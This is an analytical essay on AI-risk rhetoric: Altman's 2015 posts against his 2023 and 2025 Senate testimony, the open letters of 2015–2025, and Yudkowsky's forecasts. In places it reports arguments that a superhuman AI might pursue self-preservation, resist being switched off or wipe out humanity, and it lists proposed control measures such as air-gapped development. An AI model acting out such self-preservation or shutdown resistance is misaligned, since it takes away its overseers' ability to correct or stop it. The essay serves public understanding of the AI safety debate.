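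Neither post mentions jobs. Altman described a machine that kills people because it is indifferent to them. Humans use resources that would help with most goals, and some goals, such as self-preservation, would be easier to achieve without humans around. He compared this to washing our hands, which kills bacteria even though we have no ill will towards them. He thought somebody would probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing. Even if nobody did, survival would be a useful step towards many other goals, and he had learned as a student that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. Russell made a similar argument to the Senate in July 2023.

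The quotation also leaves out Altman's uncertainty. He wrote that most people in the field felt such machines were many years away, and that he found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether they were ten or a hundred years off. He admitted that forty years of research had brought little progress on learning and creativity, but argued that nobody understands human intelligence well enough to be reassured by this. It might emerge from a few simple methods and a great deal of computing power, in which case researchers could be one discovery away. That guess has held up, since the language models of 2023 owed much of their ability to computing power. Other parts of his argument are weaker. He gave no data for his claim that progress was "double exponential", and he suggested that we see no aliens because their machines wiped them out.

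In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, which he thought was probably still decades away. He wanted a new agency because he believed the technology industry no longer trusted the existing government. The agency would look for groups that seemed to be training such a machine, and companies working on one would periodically show the agency what their systems could do, without having to reveal how. Beyond a certain point, the law could require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidents.

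Altman's most ambitious proposal was that the first superhuman machine should have built-in rules that it must not harm humanity and must do nothing about other such machines except detect them. He conceded that nobody knew how to build this, so he also asked for large sums for safety research. He thought a superhuman machine could solve many serious problems, but that a good outcome was "not the default case".

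### The requests of 2023

Eight years later, Altman asked for some of the same things in much calmer language. Altman's (2023) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capability, along with safety tests, flexible standards and international cooperation. In 2015 he had asked for monitoring, safeguards during development and built-in rules, but had not suggested that companies should need official permission to build or release a system. The written testimony does not mention a new agency, but Altman endorsed one when Senator Lindsey Graham suggested it, and made it his first proposal to Kennedy.

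The testimony and the posts differ most in how they describe the danger. In the testimony Altman never used the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". He wrote that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and described efforts to test future models for capabilities that could destabilise public safety and national security. This doesn't strictly contradict the posts, because in 2015 he was writing about a machine that did not yet exist. But he included a section on economic effects and did not mention the end of humanity, which is almost exactly the emphasis Blumenthal had wrongly read into the old quotation.

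Altman was blunter six days after the hearing, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). He and fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "the possibility of existential risk" meant the world could not simply react to events. They thought AI systems might conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the largest projects and restrict the release of their systems. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction the following week. It is hard to accuse him of hiding his views, but he stated them most plainly where senators could not question him.

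OpenAI also wanted to leave today's systems out of this scheme because it considered their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. A writer at the blog Jabberwocking objected that Altman was offering to regulate only something "the better part of 20 years" away, and called the idea "pie in the sky". The objection has some merit, though Altman had told the senators openly that he did not want licences for what models could do in 2023. Whether the threshold was an evasion depends on how soon a company would cross it, and the founders expected that to happen sooner than their critic did.

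### Other words that came back

Like Blumenthal, Senator Durbin confronted Altman with something he had said. He reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast earlier that year that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, does not cover generative AI. Durbin asked what lessons the law held for AI, and Altman replied that he did not yet know the right answer and would love to collaborate on one. The podcast statement had some practical use because it concerned a particular law, so a senator could ask whether Altman still stood by it. When Graham asked directly, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230.

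Marcus reproached OpenAI by quoting its original aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that seven years later the company was largely beholden to Microsoft, its biggest backer. In May 2025, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester raised a similar challenge when she asked Altman about OpenAI's reorganisation and about honouring its charter, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025). Both were asking whether the company had kept a promise, which is easier to check than whether a danger is real.

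One of the most familiar quotations comes from Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left it. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, quotes his description of superintelligence as "our greatest existential threat" alongside warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Russell. By 2025 the topic had reached podcasts. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports that Senator Cruz asked Musk on his show about the risk of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and that Cruz celebrated the defeat of European-style regulation.

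The heads of the other leading laboratories had made fewer public statements that could be quoted back to them. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts of his 2015 posts, "especially Dario". This was Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic and testified about the dangers of AI, including biological weapons, two months after Altman did. In April 2023 a user reposted Altman's essays on the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. A commenter there recalled a video from about 2017 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and others suggested a period of rapid development, perhaps to provoke regulation while the stakes were still low. This is a stranger's recollection and is weak evidence.

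### Sincere or self-interested?

Many people who quoted Altman's posts took their early date as proof that he meant them. One LessWrong commenter called them an honest account of his views because he wrote them before he had "a personal financial or reputational stake" in AGI. The hearing offered some support for this. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman and had just criticised the company at length, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". This carries more weight coming from a critic, though a person's manner is poor evidence of what they will do.

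The date of Altman's posts is slightly less helpful than it looks. He told the Senate in 2025 that he and his colleagues had formed OpenAI "more than 10 years ago". Taken literally, that would put its beginnings within about two months of the posts, though he was probably speaking loosely. Still, he had the company in mind before the end of 2015, and the posts already contain part of its rationale. He wrote that a great deal would depend on the first superhuman machine, and that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". These beliefs would give anyone who counted himself among the good guys a reason to build the machine himself.

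Altman later defended OpenAI's founding plan by arguing that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans restrain a few villains. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes this and mocks the discussion of who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, "as if it were a microwave". Altman's first post supports this criticism, because the indifferent machine it described had no villain behind it, so having many well-meaning users would not obviously help.

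Altman's behaviour around the 2023 hearing does not fit well with one suspicion about the warnings, that they are advertising meant to make AI products seem powerful. The evening before, he was reassuring when he demonstrated ChatGPT at a dinner with more than 60 members of the House of Representatives, "to much amusement", as someone present told CNN. Representative Ro Khanna said that Altman's most helpful contribution had been "ramping down the hype". According to Khanna, Altman used the same lines at the dinner about tools and creatures, tasks and jobs, that he gave Blumenthal the next day.

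The other interpretation is that Altman wanted rules that would keep competitors out. Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which only big companies can cope with the burden of the rules. Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that watch them. Altman also offered to recommend people to run the new agency. But he told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects from licensing. Such a threshold would protect start-ups while they were small but apply once they became serious rivals, so it doesn't rule out a desire to limit competition.

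Altman also rejected the six-month pause, the proposal that would have constrained OpenAI soonest. He argued that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of time. He also said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. A pause would therefore have affected the company little, and agreeing to one would not have proved much.

### How much is an admission worth?

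Readers tend to treat Altman's sentence as an admission, and admissions are persuasive because people rarely say damaging things about themselves without good reason. The best admissions also draw on inside knowledge, as when a tobacco company with its own research concedes that cigarettes are harmful. In 2015 Altman had no company building AI and no private results. He recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and his argument broadly follows it. He looks disinterested because he wrote before OpenAI existed, but that also means he was writing as a well-read outsider. By 2023 he had inside knowledge, but also a great deal to gain or lose from what senators believed.

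Altman's warning was not independent of the others. He thanked, among others, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, the institute that Bourgon later represented at the Senate forum. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* noted at the time that his remarks followed recent ones by Musk and Gates. Counting Bostrom, Musk and Altman as three separate witnesses therefore probably counts the same argument more than once.

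The sentence shows that people with an interest in building the technology shared the worry, and that OpenAI's chief executive cannot claim that nobody had thought of the danger. That could matter a good deal in a dispute about responsibility. But a senator can't learn from it how likely the danger is, since Altman himself didn't claim to know.

### The testimony of May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Altman appeared before Congress for the first time in two years, at a Senate hearing that the Commerce Committee, under Cruz, had called "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, did not ask for licences. He wrote about chips, energy and a $500 billion building programme, and argued that AI developed under American leadership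 had to prevail over authoritarian AI. He acknowledged that AGI would create "new risk areas" and would have to be safe, and predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

Altman went further in his spoken answers. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and he later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2023 he had proposed tests that a model must pass before release. Cruz told Fox Business that all four witnesses agreed a "heavy-handed" approach would be disastrous. Altman could have agreed with that in 2023 too, but if Lima-Strong's summary is right, he rejected something much more specific at the hearing.

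| | 2015 posts | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How near is it? | Superhuman machines probably decades away | AGI may take a long time; more dangerous systems perhaps not very far off | AGI before President Trump leaves office |
| Danger named | The death of every human | "Significant harm to the world" | "New risk areas" |
| Rules | A new agency, monitoring, safeguards during development | A licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits | No request for licences; mandatory vetting before release "disastrous" |
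| Effect on the US lead | A little regulation is unlikely to cost it | Slowing US industry could help China | Rules must not slow US companies |

The change in the first row makes the others harder to explain. Altman reminded the committee that Brockman had testified in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, and said OpenAI was now confident of reaching it during Trump's time in office, which would mean by January 2029 and within Brockman's very wide range. A man who feared these machines when they seemed decades away should want more protection as they get closer, unless he has learned something reassuring. Altman may have, since OpenAI had years of experience testing and releasing models by then. In his written testimony, he mentions OpenAI's relentless testing but does not explain why outside checks had become unnecessary.

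The theory that Altman wanted licences to shut out competitors also fits 2025 poorly. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, so OpenAI had more to protect than in 2023, yet he had stopped asking for licences. One could reply that American licences would not bind Chinese rivals, who worried him more by this time. In 2023 he had also warned that a badly designed licensing agency could let China pull ahead, but he still wanted an agency.

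Altman's view also differed from that of other industry leaders. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, to help set standards for AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that the heads of the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, as did the president of Microsoft. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful."

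The simplest explanation that fits all three dates is that Altman believed both that AI was dangerous and that OpenAI was the right organisation to face the danger. That would lead him to ask for rules when they looked likely to restrain everybody and to resist them once they seemed likely to slow OpenAI down. This is a guess about his motives, and commercial pressure would explain his later resistance equally well. Either way, his 2015 posts, however sincere, were a poor guide to what he would ask of lawmakers ten years later.

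Cruz and Altman both defended light regulation in 2025 by pointing to the race with China. Altman had considered almost the same argument in his second post of 2015, noting that some people feared regulation would slow the US down and let another country build the machine first. He replied that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start and density of talent" of American companies. A senator quoting Altman's old words to him in 2025 would have done better to use this passage than the sentence about the end of humanity, because the senator could then have asked him what had changed.

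## What did the open letters of 2023–2025 say about earlier warnings?

In July 2023 Russell told senators that humanity had ignored a warning from 1951. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published four months earlier, refers to nothing that old. Russell and Bengio were among the experts consulted by the Future of Life Institute's staff while they wrote it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The earliest statement in the letter's text comes from 2017, and the earliest date in its footnotes is 2016. The sentences that people signed in May 2023 and October 2025 do not mention the past. Organisers, signatories and reporters added historical context, most of it recent.

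### The pause letter and its footnotes

The Future of Life Institute's letter opens with the claim that AI able to compete with human intelligence could gravely endanger society. It describes this danger as "shown by extensive research", with a footnote citing twelve works, and "acknowledged by top AI labs", with a footnote citing two press interviews. Another footnote cites two reports as evidence that AI systems now compete with people at general tasks.

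| Year given | Work | Type | Cited as evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Risk book | Risk |
| 2017 | Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | Risk book | Risk |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | Risk book | Risk |
| 2020 | Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | Book on alignment | Risk |
| 2021 | Bender and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | Ethics paper | Risk |
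| 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues, *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* | Ethics paper | Risk |
| 2022 | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, *Current and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor* | Extinction-risk paper | Risk |
| 2022 | Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Extinction-risk paper | Risk |
| 2022 | Cohen and colleagues, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* | Alignment paper | Risk |
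| 2022 | Hendrycks and Mazeika, *X-risk Analysis for AI Research* | Extinction-risk paper | Risk |
| 2022 | Ngo, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* | Alignment paper | Risk |
| 2023 | Eloundou and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs* | Forecast of effects on jobs | Risk |
| 2023 | Perrigo in *Time*, on Demis Hassabis | Press interview | Acknowledgement by laboratories |
| 2023 | Ordonez and colleagues for ABC News, on Sam Altman | Press interview | Acknowledgement by laboratories |
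| 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* | Study of GPT-4's abilities | Current ability |
| 2023 | OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Company report | Current ability |

None of the sixteen was more than ten years old in March 2023. Bostrom's book first appeared in 2014, two years before the date in the footnote, but that still makes it less than a decade old. Nine of the twelve works on risk date from 2020 or later. (Two further footnotes, on a legal standard of safety and on technologies that society has restrained, give no dates.)

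The count doesn't refute the claim that experts had warned for decades, since Turing, Wiener and Good did write such warnings. People worried about GPT-4 also had good reason to cite recent work. But the pause letter isn't evidence of a long history of warnings, and its drafters didn't present it as such.

The letter's word "shown" is too strong for some of the works it cites. Most of those on loss of control are arguments about how a capable system would pursue its goals, because nobody had built such a system to study. The ethics papers deal mainly with harm from language models already in use, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" objected to the letter that cited them. The list is also not fully independent of the letter, since Russell advised on the text and Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, is president of the Future of Life Institute.

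The evidence for "acknowledged by top AI labs" is even more recent. *Time* published its article on Hassabis less than ten weeks before the letter, and ABC News published its interview with Altman six days before. The ABC headline quotes Altman as "a little bit scared of this". The drafters could have used his far stronger 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity, which Blumenthal read to him in May 2023. Whether or not they knew of it, they were showing that lab heads were worried at the time, so they did not need to show how long the worry had lasted.

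The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and responded, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had not said when that point would come, so its statement supports outside review in principle, but the case for doing it immediately has to come from the rest of the letter.

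The letter also makes a different kind of historical claim, that "society has hit pause on other technologies". The footnoted examples are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. In its answers to critics, the institute added the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists and government experts agreed to prohibit some experiments and wrote rules for the rest. Asilomar is a precedent for stopping, and citing it doesn't require anyone to have predicted AI. It is an imperfect precedent because the biologists had halted their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the pause letter were asking a few companies to halt theirs.

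### The Asilomar AI Principles

Only one passage in the pause letter resembles Russell's complaint about Turing. The letter quotes a principle from a "widely-endorsed" source, which holds that advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and calls for planning and resources to match. It adds that this planning "is not happening". By this account, experts had given advice that nobody followed, but they had given it only six years earlier.

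The advice came from the institute's January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, the site of the 1975 meeting. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) called it a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how staff collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into draft principles and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. Small groups then argued over the wording, and a final survey measured support for each version. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

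"Widely-endorsed" is a fair description of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Its page shows 5,720 signatures, and an older count on the same page includes 1,200 researchers in AI and robotics. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recounts the conference and reprints the principles.

It is less clear what the signatories were endorsing. A "profound change" can be a good one, and *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) found that some supporters understood it that way. Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM, said he strongly believed the principle. He expected people working with AI to make progress on the environment, health and education, and thought autonomous AI was "too far out". Toby Walsh, an AI professor, said the same sentence would have been true of the steam engine.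 Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, expected profound change well before AI became advanced.

The list does include a principle about extinction, which the 2023 drafters did not quote. Under it, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Even this commits a signatory to very little, because someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can sign it and conclude that almost nothing needs to be done.

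Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about this principle and got very different answers. Bart Selman of Cornell University was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero. Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed the principle but was uneasy about what he saw as its unstated premise, that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University worried that multiplying a big enough catastrophe by even a probability of 0.000001 per cent gives a figure that can mislead.

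Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, complained that the principle was too vague. He would have preferred a warning that machines with human-level abilities or better pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled. He also observed that the principle leaves out the claim that the usual methods of building superhuman systems carry an appreciable existential risk. That is the central claim of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky.

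Weld raised a similar objection to another principle, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. As a scientist he agreed with it, but he thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence might arrive very soon. He worried more about job losses and terrorists using AI than about "Skynet", the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, read the same principle as advice to prepare for the most capable AI possible, as cryptographers prepare for the worst case.

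Bengio's 2017 comment is especially interesting given what he later told the Senate. In the remarks the institute published, he named irresponsible or malicious use of AI for personal gain as one of the greatest dangers, and argued that a more equal society would reduce it. These were serious concerns, but he did not warn there that machines might take control.

### The research letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had already drawn signatures from many of the field's leading names. Its web page dates the letter to 28 October, but CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January, when just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, including Russell, all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the main American association for AI (AAAI). The page now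 shows 11,251 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio, Musk, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

The 2015 letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The organisers called the possible benefits of AI huge, proposed more research on avoiding "potential pitfalls", and summed up their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". LeCun signed it but did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction. These choices are consistent, because signing the 2015 letter did not require believing in a risk of extinction.

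Journalists described the letter in more alarming terms. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced it as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". That describes the letter poorly, though it is a reasonable description of part of the attached research document. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) discussed jobs, privacy, weapons and liability for driverless cars before turning to systems that might resist being switched off.

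Russell and his co-authors argued that a "non-negligible" chance of building very general AI in the foreseeable future was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that such systems were likely. As evidence that confident denials have a bad record, they cited Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine", a story Russell also told the Senate in 2023, and the Astronomer Royal's 1956 description of interplanetary travel as "utter bilge". Their argument is sound for modest research funding, but a moratorium is a much larger request, and justifying it requires either a higher probability or a more detailed account of the potential harm.

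The research document also contains some of the earlier history that is missing from the pause letter. Russell and his co-authors cited Good's 1965 paper, but only in connection with the difficulty of verifying systems that modify themselves. They gave more space to a panel that AAAI convened in 2008–09 to consider the long-term future of AI. The open letter names the same panel among its inspirations, and it was the nearest thing the 2015 letter had to an official precedent. In the passage they quoted, panel members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", the scenario Good had described, but shared a sense that more research would be valuable on keeping complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

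### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction committed its signatories to more than either of the earlier documents did. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", which presupposes that there is such a risk. But it gives no probability, date or cause, and it makes no claim about the past.

In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who take AI's most severe risks seriously. The press release refers to "increasing concern" and a "historic coalition". These phrases present expert alarm as new, which is close to the opposite of saying that experts had warned for decades.

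The Center for AI Safety went further back, to the atomic bomb. Its press release likened the concern about AI to early discussions of atomic energy, then quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the bomb: "We knew the world would not be the same." Oppenheimer was recalling the first test explosion in July 1945, but the conversations Hendrycks wanted to revive took place before the bomb existed. The best-known result of those conversations was the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939, which encouraged President Roosevelt to speed up research on chain reactions. The physicists had foreseen the weapon, and many of them then helped to build it. This may be a more apt precedent for AI than the center intended, but it isn't an example of politicians ignoring experts.

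Hendrycks also remarked that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He used this example only to argue that it was not too early to set up institutions. He could have made more of it, because epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for years.

KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* quotes an interview in which Hendrycks said that many experts had been "silently speaking among each other" and that the center had to get them to "come out of the closet". His account may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it, and politicians could not have ignored warnings that experts gave only to one another.

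News reports on the statement mostly covered current events. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times report, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories and stressed that industry leaders were warning about technology they were building themselves. KSL mentioned the pause letter, published two months earlier. Turing's 1951 lecture came up in July, when Russell cited it alongside the statement in his testimony.

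### The statement of October 2025

The organisers of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* seem to have borrowed from the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The context paragraph above the 2025 statement ends with the aim of creating "common knowledge" of the rising number of experts and public figures who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The 2023 preamble is worded almost identically, except that its experts only "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously".

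The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Disagreement among experts is therefore a reason to keep the ban, and the statement does not claim that scientists agree about the danger. A sceptic can dispute whether developers should carry the burden of proof, but merely pointing out that eminent scientists disagree does not defeat the demand.

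The quotations released with the 2025 superintelligence statement are about the near future. Bengio wrote that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* (2025). Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The signatory who wrote in Asia Times called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban". The word "prohibition" in the statement favours the Asia Times reading. Russell's reading is also possible, since the prohibition would lift once its conditions were met, but one of those conditions is public support, which is not a safety measure.

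Mr Branding (2025), an anonymous blog and therefore a weak source, reports that the document also cites earlier public remarks by industry leaders, even though Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not signed it. If so, the organisers, like Blumenthal in 2023, used a company leader's earlier words to support a demand he had not endorsed. Musk's absence was more surprising than the others' because he had signed both the 2015 letter and the call for a pause.

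By the time Akhil reported almost 65,000 signatures, the institute listed eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the singer Kate Bush. Support from Gordon-Levitt and Bush is evidence of public feeling, which the statement treats as important in its own right, but it does not strengthen an argument that rests on expertise in AI.

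### How much did the signatories agree?

The Future of Life Institute faced questions about the pause letter's signatories within days of publishing it. Some signatories had qualified their support, and other people on the list said they had never signed. The institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked on social media, and said it had since verified the names at the top of the list. It also said that not all the genuine signatories "agree with us a hundred percent", and that full consensus on such difficult questions was probably impossible. Most of them had seen the text only when the institute asked them to sign.

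The institute told critics who thought the letter fed the hype around AI that general AI was possible and might come sooner than many had expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added, and it called the subject polarising "even for scientists who work on AI every day". This was more candid than the letter, which used the phrase "shown by extensive research" and did not show how divided the field was. The institute also believed that the leading laboratories "would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to carry on. It gave no evidence for this, and in May Altman told the Senate that he preferred audits and safety standards.

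Other critics suspected that the drafters cared only about the distant future. The institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and concentrated economic power, and that the two kinds of problem were "not mutually exclusive". It cited its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons.

Some later claims of agreement were less careful. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), Russell called an article in *Science* about extreme AI risks "a consensus paper by leading experts". Such a paper records a consensus among the people who agreed to write it, and surveys are a better guide to what the rest of the field thinks.

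Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the May 2023 statement, later explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". He was probably unusual, but the statement is only 22 words long, and the organisers counted him among the experts who had warned of extinction.

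## How does "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" present its authors' past predictions?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. The publisher's blurb begins its history in 2023, when hundreds of "AI luminaries" signed a letter about the risk of extinction, and complains that the race to build AI has only intensified since. But it also calls Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, "two of the field's earliest researchers", and Yudkowsky was publishing forecasts of catastrophe in 1999. Readers deciding whether to believe the book's argument have good reason to ask how the earlier forecasts turned out. In the introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares admit one large change of mind, then rest their case on a kind of prediction that Yudkowsky's missed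 dates don't count against.

### How MIRI began

Yudkowsky and Soares call their organisation, MIRI, the first organised group to raise the problem. They also admit that Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence in 2000, doubted in 2001 that it would be friendly, and judged the problem hard in 2003. Collier gives a similar outline in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence, soon became more concerned about the risks, and reorganised the institute accordingly. It later became MIRI. Soares joined in 2014 and is now its president.

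Including this counts in the authors' favour. But it qualifies the word "first", because the institute began by trying to bring about the event that its leaders now want governments to ban. The worry was also older than the institute. Good wrote in 1959 about giving intelligent machines the aim of serving human beings, and Nick Bostrom seems to have raised a related point with Yudkowsky in December 1998. According to someone who later quoted their mailing list messages in an online discussion, Yudkowsky argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent system choose its own morality, and Bostrom answered that a system could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Bostrom's point is now a standard premise of the case for AI risk.

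Bourgon left this beginning out of his December 2023 statement to the senators. Nothing he wrote was false, but a senator who read the founding date beside a "forward-looking" focus on safety would naturally have assumed that the institute had worked on safety for all 23 years. The decade or so of alignment research he also mentioned is a better guide to how long it had done that work.

### Hard calls and easy calls

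In the book's introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". Quirk quotes their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* A person who buys a single lottery ticket will not win, though nobody can predict the winning numbers. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each molecule will go. In such cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

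Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date of superintelligence as hard to predict but its result as easy to predict. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal website Lawfare, notes that they spend little time forecasting how soon human-level AI might arrive. They insist only that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and they call the disaster that would follow "horribly straightforward". Bourgon had made much the same distinction to the Senate, calling technical progress "notoriously difficult" to forecast but naming extinction as the most likely result.

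The distinction is sound in itself. Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but that is little evidence about whether such a machine would be docile. Similarly, Yudkowsky can be wrong about a date without being wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

The outcome is not an "easy" call in the way the lottery and the ice are. We know how many lottery combinations lose, and everyone has seen ice melt and physicists can explain it, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The authors offer something closer to a counting argument, in which very few of the goals a machine might have would leave room for people. According to Collier, they write that an AI with strange purposes would no more happen to keep humans flourishing than humans would happen to put a prime number of stones in every house. This works if training gives a machine goals that are more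 or less random with respect to human welfare. Many critics deny that, so the call is easy only for readers who accept the premise.

Yudkowsky himself seems to have been much less certain of doom in the past. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reports in his audit of Yudkowsky's forecasts, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), that Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of doom at "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s. Kraus reports that by the time the book appeared, Yudkowsky had told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. A memory is weak evidence of what someone once believed, but the gap is large. If the argument is as simple as melting ice, it is odd that he once thought the odds were about even.

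Yudkowsky gave a reason for at least some of his pessimism in a post of 1 April 2022. In the post, ostensibly a joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". If his estimate rose because people were not trying, it depends partly on a judgement about how companies and governments behave. Good's remark about lemmings was a similar judgement, and neither is much like a prediction from thermodynamics.

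### The forecasts themselves

Most of what follows comes from Garfinkel's audit. The last column of the table shows how each subject turns up in the 2025 book.

| When | What Yudkowsky expected | Outcome so far | In the 2025 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result | Date wrong; result untested | A fictional AI invents microscopic self-replicating factories |
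| 2001 | His own team's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Wrong | The authors admit that he set out to build a superintelligence |
| 2008 | A small team with a key insight and little computing power sets off an intelligence explosion | Progress has so far needed enormous computing power | A new technique makes one company's AI suddenly much more capable |
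| For years before the deep learning boom | Neural networks are unpromising | Wrong, as he has admitted | The authors discuss neural networks at length |

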